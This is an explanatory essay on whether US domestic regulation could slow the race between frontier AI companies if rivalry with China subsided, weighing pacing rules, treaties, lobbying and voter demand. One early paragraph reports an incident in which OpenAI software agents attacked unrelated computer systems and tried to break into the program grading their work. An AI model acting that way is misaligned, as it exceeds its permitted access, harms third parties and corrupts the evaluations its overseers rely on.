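# Whether domestic regulation could restrain the race between AI companies if rivalry between states subsided

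## Companies, states and the kinds of rule in question

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and each wants to stay ahead of the others. People who work on AI governance, the study of how laws and institutions can steer the technology, disagree about what could slow these companies down. One common argument is that a government can license, slow or shut down a company, but no higher authority can restrain a state. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, by which they do not mean disorder. On this view, the hard problem is interstate rivalry, the competition between governments for power and security, here mainly between the United States and China. If that rivalry subsided, governments could restrain the companies through ordinary law. Whether they would do so depends on what drives the companies, how strict the law is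 meant to be, and what "subsided" means.

### The companies and why they may race

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable yet built. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the business formerly known as xAI. Chinese developers are behind them. In May 2026 Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* cited a Commerce Department analysis that put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the American frontier.

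Safety work at these companies matters more than it did when models only answered questions. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's software agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to break into the program that graded their work. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but he adds that milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

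Racing here means cutting safety work or testing time to train or release a model before a competitor does. A company that drops two weeks of tests to beat a rival's launch is racing, even if its model comes out late. A company may also release models often because its research is going well, which is not racing if it tests each one fully.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a critical reply to Amodei, Karpf (2026) describes a few unencumbered companies competing for market share and investors' money. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point to the very large stock market listings that Anthropic and OpenAI have been pursuing, and to a White House that does not want to lose its edge over China. They add that any leading company could, in theory, slow down whenever it liked.

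Game theory has a familiar account of why none does so alone. Suppose two companies can each either complete their tests or hurry. The invented numbers below show how much the first company values each outcome.

| | Rival completes its tests | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Company completes its tests | 3 | 1 |
| Company hurries | 4 | 2 |

Each company gains one point by hurrying, whatever its rival does. Both therefore hurry and end with 2, although each would get 3 if both completed their tests. If a government imposes a penalty worth two points on any company that hurries, hurrying yields 2 when the rival completes its tests and 0 when the rival hurries, while completing the tests yields 3 or 1. Both companies then complete their tests. A company in this position can sincerely ask for a law that binds it, provided the law also binds its competitors.

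The top prize may be smaller than the one in the table. If hurrying while the rival waits were worth only 2.5, for example because a careless launch could end in disaster for everyone, each company would prefer to wait if it could be sure the other was waiting. Proof could then largely replace punishment. Amodei's first proposal fits this case: each developer would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, so that others could verify what it does. He also proposes a common limit on the rate of progress, but competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to any waiver of that law. Huamani and Chan quote him as saying that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules under such a waiver.

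*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX and the chair of Google DeepMind all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. David Sacks, a former Trump official, replied that OpenAI and Anthropic should slow down without waiting for the government, and that if they did not, their appeal was a bid to capture the regulators. The model allows a more charitable explanation of their reluctance to slow down alone, but it cannot be used to distinguish sincere companies from insincere ones, since both would wait for a law.

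Companies do sometimes hold back alone. OpenAI delayed its Astra model that same month to strengthen safeguards (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Amodei also believes in a "race to the top". He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that recruits tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and those companies then take an interest in the practice. He still calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". All of this testimony comes from people with a stake in the outcome, and it is better evidence of the incentive to cut tests short than of how often companies have done so.

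### Four kinds of binding rule

A government that wanted to change these incentives could choose among four main kinds of rule, ranging from mild to severe.

| Rule | What it stops a company from doing |
|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | Keeping its safety plans or its incidents secret; it may still train and release any model |
| Licensing | Training or releasing a model before the government has approved it |
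| Pacing rule | Raising its models' capabilities, or the inputs to building them, faster than a legal limit allows |
| Pause | Training or releasing models of a given kind at all, for a set time or until a condition is met |

Voluntary pledges have no place on this scale, because a company can abandon them without breaking the law.

Two proposals in Congress are examples from the middle of the scale. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime, under which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, contains the first pacing rule in a federal proposal. The rule would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, require companies to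 limit growth in capabilities or in inputs such as training compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

How a pacing rule would work in daily practice is less settled. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what "pacing" means, so its supporters and opponents argue past each other. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) make the most specific suggestions, in *How to pace the US frontier*. One option would require a company to use at least 70 percent of its computing power to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety work whose code and results it must publish. That leaves at most 5 percent for everything else, including secret research on stronger models. Another would let companies automate their AI research only with models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. Ideally, they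 would cap risk itself and have independent assessors enforce the cap, though they concede that such judgments are subjective. Their example, a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, would compound to about 11 percent over a year.

Under the same proposal, the two strictest rules differ only in degree. Raising the share of computing power reserved for customers from 70 to 100 percent would leave none for training, which is a pause. The political difference between them is large. Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for a pause, whereas Amodei calls one infeasible and undesirable and says that pacing does not mean halting training. The executives who endorsed a slower pace in September did not endorse a pause.

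The order of severity is only rough, because a regulator that refused every licence would in effect impose a pause, while one that granted every licence would impose little more than paperwork. Severity also depends on whether a rule covers training and internal use or only public release. Amodei worries mainly that AI systems increasingly build their own successors. This happens inside the company before any release, so a licence for release alone would not cover it. The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before internal use as well as before release.

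Later evidence needs sorting by this scale, because the passage of a weak rule is little evidence that a strong one could pass. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported an Illinois bill in May 2026 that would require safety reports, and Axios wrote that the companies can live with such state laws. Writing a report takes staff time but does not delay a model. A government afraid of losing to China therefore has little reason to oppose a disclosure requirement, and adopting one during the rivalry does not show that it would accept a pacing rule, which is designed to slow development.

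### What it could mean for rivalry to subside

An end to the rivalry between the United States and China could mean at least three situations, with different consequences for AI companies.

In the most demanding of them, the two governments agree on mutual limits and each can verify that the other complies. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, Barnett and Scher (2025) call for states to build the technical and legal means to stop AI development on demand, and eventually to use them to halt it worldwide. Huamani and Chan set out Amodei's list of possible agreements, which begins with a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, followed by shared testing before release, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and finally limits on the overall rate of progress. Only the last two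 would directly slow anyone down. A treaty against using AI to make biological weapons could be valuable and verified but still leave the companies racing much as before.

If rivalry eased because states made a verified agreement on the speed of AI development, the argument that governments would then restrain their companies would be partly true by definition. The United States could keep a promise to limit AI development only by restraining American companies, so domestic rules would be how it carried out the treaty. The argument is a more substantive prediction when no treaty obliges governments to act.

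One of these is a political thaw, in which leaders meet, officials exchange warnings about accidents, and tensions ease, but neither side accepts a limit. The hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House agreed with China in autumn 2026 falls into this category. A thaw might make American politicians less fearful, but the reason for their fear would remain, since China could still speed up at any time and the United States would have no right to object.

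Finally, one side might fall so far behind that it no longer counts as a rival. How far behind it must be depends on how much the leader wants to slow down. Amodei, as Berkowitz quotes him, holds that the American lead limits how far democracies can pace themselves. If the lead is eight months and a rule halves the speed of American developers while Chinese developers carry on as before, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and vanishes after sixteen months. A three-year lead would last six years. Chinese developers might not carry on as before, because they learn partly from American models, but the arithmetic still illustrates why a modest lead might allow a modest pacing rule but not a long pause. This situation would also best isolate commercial motives, because rivalry with China could not explain why American companies went on racing with no serious foreign competitor in sight.

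These situations can overlap or undercut one another. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that a safety protocol with China was possible only because the United States was ahead. If so, any easing of rivalry would depend on that lead. Barnett and Scher also describe a scenario in which the American government itself races to establish control over AI worldwide. That might end the rivalry, but only after it had become more intense than ever. In another of their scenarios, AI progress slows because states threaten to sabotage each other's projects, so slower progress doesn't prove that rivalry has subsided.

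### Will, power and cause

The question of whether domestic regulation could restrain the companies has three parts, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

A government must first want to restrain its companies. The Republican-led Congress of 2025 and 2026 declined to pass restrictions on AI, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), and the Democrats plan many once they take over in January 2027. This is at least an announced change of will, and it came from an American election.

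Power here means what a willing government could do, legally and in practice. Lifland and colleagues think the United States could make its companies pace development today with almost no preparation. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution is more cautious. In an interview with Huamani and Chan, Tabassi said that regulation will have less force until there are scientifically valid ways to test models. Courts might also strike down a rule, however strongly Congress supported it.

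The remaining question is whether rivalry between states determines a government's will or power to regulate. If a government adopts a pacing rule while the rivalry is at full strength, rivalry did not prevent it. If the rivalry subsides and still no strong rule follows, something else stood in the way, perhaps the companies' money, the constitution or the lack of reliable tests. A politician's remark that China makes regulation impossible is weaker evidence than either outcome, because someone who opposed regulation for other reasons would have good reason to say the same thing.

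In December 2026, the only binding US rules for frontier developers are mild ones, state disclosure laws such as those of California and New York. Federal review of new models is informal, and the framework behind it gives the government no authority to block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, June 2026). Six companies have promised to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, but the pledges remain voluntary (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). No federal statute requires developers to hold a licence, sets the pace of development or imposes a pause.

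## The view that rivalry between states is the main obstacle

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people can rely on each other's promises only if a common power punishes those who break them. Without such a power, whoever keeps a promise first cannot be sure the other side will follow, and even a peaceable person has reason to attack first. Hobbes thought kings had always been in this condition because nobody ruled over them, so they watched each other across their borders with weapons ready.

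The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz built *Theory of International Politics* (1979) on the same contrast. Inside a state, some bodies have the right to command and others the duty to obey, an arrangement Waltz called hierarchy. Between states nobody has that right, so each must protect itself and consider whether a partner in any bargain will gain more and later use that gain against it. Waltz based the distinction on who has the right to intervene, not on the level of violence, since civil wars can be bloodier than wars between countries. A company wronged by a competitor can go to court, but a wronged state must rely on itself and its allies.

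Applied to AI, the contrast implies that competition between OpenAI and Google is easier to stop than competition between the United States and China.

### Fining companies and fining states

The earlier example of two rushing companies left out how a government catches an offender. Suppose now that each company gets 4 if both are careful and 2 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets 5 and the careful one gets 1. As before, a company gains 1 by rushing whatever the other does, so any expected fine above 1 deters rushing.

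The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If inspectors catch one offender in four, the fine must exceed 4, which is all a company earns when both companies are careful. If they catch one in ten, it must exceed 10, twice the most a company can earn by rushing, and the offender may go bankrupt before paying. Larger fines can therefore make up for poor inspection only to a point, beyond which the government needs better inspectors or a non-financial penalty, such as refusing a licence.

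Two states in the same position face the same temptation, but nobody can levy the fine. Both rush and end with 2.

### Why a fearful government might spare its own companies

The race between AI companies and the rivalry between states are separate contests, but they are linked because the government that could fine the companies is also competing with other states.

Suppose the two companies are American, and their government values each outcome at the sum of what the companies get. That sum is 8 if the government fines rushing and 4 if it does not, so with no foreign rival, fining is better by 4. Now suppose China is also racing, and the government thinks that falling behind would mean a loss of 20 and that restraining its own companies raises the chance of falling behind by 30 percentage points. The fine now brings an expected loss of 6 and a gain of 4, so the government lets the companies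 rush.

Better relations could make the government less afraid of falling behind. If it put the loss from falling behind at 10 instead of 20, the expected loss from the fine would drop to 3 and fining would be worthwhile again. A longer lead would instead reduce the risk that restraint adds. If restraint added 10 percentage points of risk instead of 30, with the loss still at 20, the expected loss would be 2. The fear does not have to disappear in either case, though a stricter rule would need a larger change.

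American officials reason this way in public. Lawfare quotes Vice President JD Vance's worry that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and notes that members of Congress and people in the industry often cite the race with China as grounds for light regulation. *Regulate or Compete?*, a 2023 newsletter from Navigating AI Risks, found earlier uses of the argument against privacy rules and antitrust bills. Jianli Yang, a Chinese dissident who favours federal regulation of AI, predicted in *The National Interest* in July 2025 that worries about domestic innovation would be "far less urgent without the geopolitical rivalry".

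Ferguson (2026) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that in May 2026 President Trump postponed an order on reviews of new models and told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. This episode supports the view less clearly than it first appears to, because the reviews were to be voluntary and would have added very little risk of falling behind. Either that fear was so great that even voluntary reviews seemed too risky, or there was another reason for the delay. Politico attributed it to opposition from David Sacks.

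### Amodei's version: a lead to spend

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Dario Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI untenable. He argued that if every company in the democracies slowed down, by agreement or by decree, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to enforce a halt on them. He proposed instead to lengthen the democracies' lead by denying those countries chips and chip-making machines for a few years. Democracies could use this buffer to build AI more carefully, while still moving fast enough to win comfortably. They could then deal with the race among their own companies through regulation and industry standards, "under the umbrella of a common legal framework".

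Amodei made the argument more briefly at Davos the same month. According to a transcript published by the World Economic Forum, the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, told him that he could just slow down. He answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to get. He said that if America stopped selling them chips, the competition would be "between me and Demis", and that he was "very confident" the two could work it out. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and was sitting beside him, agreed that a slightly slower pace might be good but said it would require coordination.

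The Davos remark makes the domestic part of the problem sound easier than it is. It leaves out OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX, any of which could undermine an informal agreement between two executives who get on well. The essay's appeal to law is stronger because a law would bind those companies too.

Amodei has not treated rivalry as a reason to put off all regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he asked for mandatory outside testing of the largest models and a government power to block their release, modelled on aircraft regulation. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. He did not make these measures conditional on a longer lead, though he wanted a coalition of democracies to share chips among its members and withhold them from adversaries.

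By September Amodei had moved well beyond the "slight moderation" he had thought possible in January. He now held that companies must slow the pace, and listed coordination with authoritarian governments as the last of three steps that need not come strictly in order. In December he said a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, but he doubted that such an agreement would last, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026). On his account, rivalry limits how strict domestic rules can be, and it limits a pause most of all.

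### Ferguson's version: détente

Niall Ferguson, a historian at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, would rather reduce the fear itself. He describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. He compares the companies to the five Mafia families in *The Godfather*, fighting over a new market while the authorities look on helplessly, and the superpowers to the United States and the Soviet Union before the Cuban Missile Crisis. China is behind, and the American government's stated strategy is global dominance in AI. Ferguson considers Beijing's insecurity rational and thinks it could lead China to seize control of the waters around Taiwan, which produces nearly all of the most sophisticated chips.

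He proposes détente, a negotiated easing of tension, with arms control extended to AI. The two countries would use their joint dominance to stop the spread of models as good at breaking into computers as Anthropic's Mythos, much as the nuclear powers tried to do with nuclear weapons from the late 1960s. If the superpowers competed less frantically, he argues, American companies would have less need to behave like the Mafia.

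That last step matters most for domestic regulation, but Ferguson does little to support it. He wants the companies to make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public, but leaves open whether the federal government or a company that wins the war outright would impose order on them. His historical parallel doesn't help much either. By his own dates, arms control steadied the nuclear race in the 1970s and 1980s, while the Mafia wars lasted until federal trials in the mid-1980s. He doesn't connect those trials to better relations with Moscow.

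Ferguson and Amodei also recommend policies that may counteract each other. In May 2026 Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI, and Ferguson quotes its aim of locking in a 12-to-24-month lead. He fears that such a lead would invite China to act before it was too late. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that Beijing did react angrily when Amodei's September plan again asked Washington to withhold chips. In the terms of the example, withholding chips makes it less likely that restraint would put America behind, but it may raise what each side expects to lose by coming second. Neither Ferguson nor Amodei tries to work out which effect is larger.

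### Treaties without a judge

States sometimes restrain themselves with no authority above them. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their arsenals, banned some kinds of nuclear test and found ways to check on each other. Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) is the best-known account of how repeated dealings can sustain cooperation without an enforcer.

Suppose, with the payoffs above, that each state is careful until it catches the other rushing, and then always rushes. A state that cheats gains 1 at once, by getting 5 instead of 4, but loses 2 in every later round, by getting 2 instead of 4. If the chance of another round is always above one in three, the average number of rounds still to come is more than a half, so the expected loss is more than 1 and exceeds the gain from cheating.

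Those who see rivalry as the main obstacle reply that AI breaks the conditions under which this works. One condition is that no single act of cheating gains too much. If a secret sprint were worth 20 instead of 5, the cheater would gain 16 at once, and the chance of another round would have to exceed eight in nine to deter cheating. Amodei plainly believes that a lead in AI is this kind of prize. In the June essay, he compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. If a lead in AI turns out to be worth about as much as a lead in most other technologies, the case for treaties is much stronger.

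Repeated dealing also depends on each side noticing when the other cheats. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a forbidden training run may happen in a data centre that looks like any other. Chatham House, the London think tank, holds that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential models and training processes. The papers in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) reach a similar conclusion about traditional arms control, and propose new arrangements such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

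*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence on how such bargains might go, drawn from 43 sessions of a game in which teams played the American and Chinese governments and their technology companies. Deception was common even after the players had agreed to slow down, and agreements drafted in a hurry near the end often collapsed. Cooperation usually came only when a government intervened from above, for example by partnering with its companies or nationalising them. That fits the contrast between hierarchy and anarchy well. But companies also raced each other without a push from the state, especially when governments left them alone. This evidence is weak, because it rests on what three facilitators remembered of a game they had designed so that companies would pull ahead unless governments acted early.

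The difficulty of verification is a reason to start work on it. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the American government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, recommends using the government's dialogue with China to prepare ways of checking compliance, and the Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* calls for a United Nations process on the same problem. Ferguson sees a reason for hope in China's being behind and therefore vulnerable. He argues that this gives China cause to negotiate now, whereas the Soviets would not discuss limits until they had caught up.

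A successful treaty would refute the most pessimistic form of the view, which holds that states can never stop racing. It would not refute the comparison between companies and states, because a company that breaks the law would still face prosecution, while a state that breaks a treaty would face only retaliation from the other party. It would also be consistent with the prediction about domestic regulation, which concerns what governments would do once the rivalry had eased.

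### Whether a government without fear would act

That prediction also assumes that a government has the power and the will to restrain its companies, but hierarchy gives it only the authority to try. The Chatham House chapter says America is reluctant to sign international agreements partly because it can regulate at home if it chooses. The chapter also concludes that governments lack the computing resources, expertise and legal authority to evaluate companies' models independently or compel disclosure, even if they wanted to impose constraints.

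Even if rivalry between states subsided, a government might lack the will to regulate. The government in the worked example gained 4 by fining companies that rushed, because it gave full weight to the benefits of care. If it thought the dangers were exaggerated, or listened mostly to the companies, it might value that gain at only 1. It would then not impose a fine, even if reduced rivalry had cut its expected loss from doing so to 3.

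Amodei himself gives reason to doubt that rivalry is the main obstacle. In the January essay he complains that American policymakers had largely rejected both of his proposals, export controls on chips and judicious regulation of AI, and he blames the trillions of dollars a year that AI could earn. Fear of China might explain why they rejected regulation, but it is hard to see how it explains their reluctance to withhold chips from China. The Trump administration did have a strategic reason for selling the chips, which was to tie China to American suppliers. When Minton Beddoes raised this at Davos, Amodei compared the reasoning to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea because it makes money for Boeing.

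## The view that commercial interests are the main obstacle

Companies and investors who hope to earn trillions of dollars from AI have reason to resist binding rules whether or not they face a Chinese rival. On this view, China mainly gives them a persuasive argument against regulation. If the rivalry faded, they would lose that argument but still have the money and motive to resist rules, and Congress would still pass nothing strict. Supporters of this view have to show both that the argument about China is weak and that it prevails because of commercial interests.

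### Abiri's case against the "Regulation Sacrifice"

The fullest attack on the argument is *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) by Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law. Abiri coined the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that each month gained adds more to national security than any oversight could, so a country should win first and write the rules later. He accepts that AI matters for security but asks whether the sacrifice would deliver what its supporters promise. It could do so only if three assumptions all held.

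Abiri questions whether a lead in AI lasts, citing Stanford's AI Index, which compared the best American and Chinese models on a website where users vote for the better of two answers. The American lead shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, it fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. The exam result is weaker evidence, because two models that both answer nearly every question correctly will score alike even if one is much more capable. The Commerce Department's later estimate of an eight-month lead is better evidence. Eight months is still short, but a short lead also leaves America less room to slow down.

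The sacrifice also makes sense only if rules slow companies down a lot. Abiri disputes this with cases from other industries. Britain's financial regulator let selected firms test new products under supervision and cut the time they needed for authorisation by 40 percent. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. He concedes that bad rules do harm, such as the Dodd-Frank Act, which raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

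These cases show that a regulator can work faster than it used to, but not that regulation causes little delay. A review of 9.9 months would outlast an eight-month lead, at least if a company had to wait for approval before training. Abiri reports that Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months. He mentions this to show that China binds its companies too, but it is equally good evidence that licensing causes delay.

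Finally, reaching the frontier first has to add more security than haste takes away. Abiri considers three periods that Dario Amodei described to the Senate in 2023. In the near term, the danger is AI-generated disinformation, and the usual remedies (labels that record a file's origin, disclosure by platforms, legal liability) all require law. Within a few years, it is biological weapons, which call for screening DNA orders and testing models. Later, it is a system that nobody can recall once it has escaped control. He adds that if a country wins without good safeguards, others may soon obtain its model, because models leak. These points make a strong case against scrapping oversight, though they are a weaker reply to someone who would accept screening and testing but fears that a pacing rule would put America behind.

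Abiri argues that the belief survives because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. He admits that this cannot explain the policymakers who sincerely want security, and suggests that they share a common human tendency to see any contest as one that somebody must lose. This is a major concession for the commercial view, because it means a weak argument can prevail through honest error as well as lobbying.

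### Whether China is running the same race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, goes further than Abiri and disputes that the race with China exists in the form Washington describes. He called the idea "the most dangerous fiction" in a 2025 paper of that name. He and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that Beijing was not racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. They said that most influential advisers there doubted AGI was close, and that the leadership cared more about spreading existing AI through the economy. In their view, the race to AGI was between American companies, which used the prospect of a Chinese AGI to justify it.

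Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of his co-authors, gives more evidence. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI, and the government has made no concerted effort to pool computing power, which a state project to build AGI would require. In October 2026 Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still judged that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence, though they added the word "yet". All of this rests largely on public documents and visible investment, and Beijing could change course without announcing it.

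If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, American companies have already been racing without a foreign competitor pursuing the same goal. This supports the view that commercial interests drive them, but it does not show how a government would behave without a foreign rival, because American officials believed throughout that they had one.

In the Lawfare article *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) accept that the United States and China compete over AI but deny that either can win. They argue that AI has no end point comparable to landing on the Moon, and that knowledge of how to build it spreads. OpenAI kept the methods behind its first reasoning model secret, but the model's release in September 2024 proved that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Arbel and Tokson allow that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft, where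 the advantage lies in factories and craft knowledge. They also allow that AI able to improve itself might produce a lasting lead, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent it. Amodei worries about such a lead, so much of the disagreement is over a technical forecast.

They are less one-sided about motives than their title suggests. They think talk of a race either puts real pressure on companies or gives them a "convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. They expect companies to balance safety and profit more carefully if there is no national policy of racing, which is closer to Ferguson's hope for détente than to the claim that rivalry makes no difference.

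### What the companies asked for

In early 2025 the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. Abiri quotes OpenAI's warning that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". The company argued that US state rules could undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models, also citing national security. Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, though both it and OpenAI wanted federal agencies to be able to assess powerful models quickly. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's comments, made in support of various requests. These included faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data, all of which would benefit OpenAI financially even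 without Chinese competition.

The argument that regulation would help China predates the current generation of AI models. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg prepared notes for a Senate hearing in which he warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, claimed that it would let China take the lead. Companies have also used China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic, which needs chips, wants the government to withhold them from China, while Nvidia, which sells them, argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Both companies may be sincere, but their positions also suit their commercial interests.

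Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* reports the investor Marc Andreessen's account of policymakers in Washington who started out in favour of regulating AI, but said that American companies had to succeed once he brought up China. Andreessen has good reason to exaggerate his own persuasiveness. But if the story is broadly true, it complicates the commercial view, because the argument worked on policymakers who believed it. If tension with China eased, Andreessen would still have his financial stake in AI, but he would lose the argument that changed their minds.

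### Lobbying and the 2026 midterms

In the first half of 2026 Anthropic nearly tripled its spending on federal lobbying, to $3.53 million, and OpenAI nearly doubled its own, to $2.22 million. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of *Financial Times* reporting. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company, according to Gold's (2026) *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

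Far more money went into elections. By late September AI developers, their executives and their investors had given over $180 million to political groups tied to the industry, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, began in 2025 with backing from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz. Super PACs with such backers set out to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them, according to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026). But the $180 million includes money from Anthropic, which has funded Public First, a rival network that favours regulation, so the total overstates what the industry spent opposing it.

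The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI bill and was running for Congress. He lost in June. These figures come from an Intercept investigation, Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, although it reported $34 million in cash. Sledge attributes the change of tactics to a backlash from voters of both parties.

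In November, the AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed also lost (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted the AI and cryptocurrency industries together and found that their side lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by 4 November. They spent $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones. Much of that was probably cryptocurrency money, given how little Leading the Future had spent by late October.

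The industry could not buy a friendly Congress in 2026, but it may not need one to avoid strict regulation. Legislators now know that sponsoring a strict bill could draw millions of dollars into their next primary, which could discourage them from introducing one. This effect is hard to measure because bills that are never introduced aren't counted as defeats. Bores himself, however, thought the spending had made AI a bigger issue.

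### What the economy stands to lose

Lobbyists would have less influence if slowing AI threatened only the companies' income. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres has so far raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent together with the accompanying stock market boom. The effect is small partly because most of the money is spent on imports. On these figures, a pause in construction would not by itself cause a deep recession, although a collapse in share prices might hurt the economy more than their rise helped it.

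Individual companies are much more exposed. *Fortune* reported that Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November 2026 lists about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue, so the company has to grow very fast to meet them. A rule that held back its next models would make that harder, and the contracts would remain even if rivalry with China eased. Yet Anthropic also asked for a slower pace while taking on these commitments, so a company's exposure does not reliably predict what it will lobby for.

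### Capture by companies and demand from voters

People who blame "commercial interests" often conflate two explanations. One is that a few companies capture the government, which then serves them at the public's expense. The other is that the public wants what the companies sell.

Steven Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution and a former energy official, makes the second argument in *Regulating AI Development* (2026). He contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which most countries could give up without missing anything in daily life. Giving up AI development would mean slower drug discovery, worse diagnoses and lower harvests. The opponents of restraint would therefore be oncologists, farmers, teachers and eventually every patient, and he doubts that any administration could resist them for long, even with a treaty in place.

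In the earlier example, a government that listened mostly to the companies undervalued a fine's benefit of 4. On Koonin's account, the fine would also deprive the public of new medicines and cheaper services worth, say, 5, so even an honest government would drop it. Limits on campaign money might end capture, but the fine would still deprive the public of these benefits.

Koonin's explanation of why climate agreements fail weakens his own argument. He says they fail because identifiable groups bear the costs immediately, while the benefits are distant and thinly spread. By the same reasoning, patients who might one day benefit from a better model would defend it less strongly than companies that would lose revenue this year, which again points to regulatory capture as the obstacle. A pacing rule would also leave existing models in use, so hospitals would keep their current diagnostic tools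 and voters would give up only improvements they had not yet seen.

Polls also count against Koonin's claim, at least for now. In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that wants America to win the technological contest with China, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Only 9 percent preferred speed with fewer rules. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restraint, found in the same year that 64 percent wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or wanted none ever. It is reassuring that sponsors with such different aims got similar results, but neither question mentioned a specific sacrifice. Koonin's claim concerns restraint that lasts for years, and he argues that today's public anger is more about energy use, jobs and surveillance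 than about frontier AI itself. Asking people whether they would accept a smaller pension or a later cancer drug would test his claim better.

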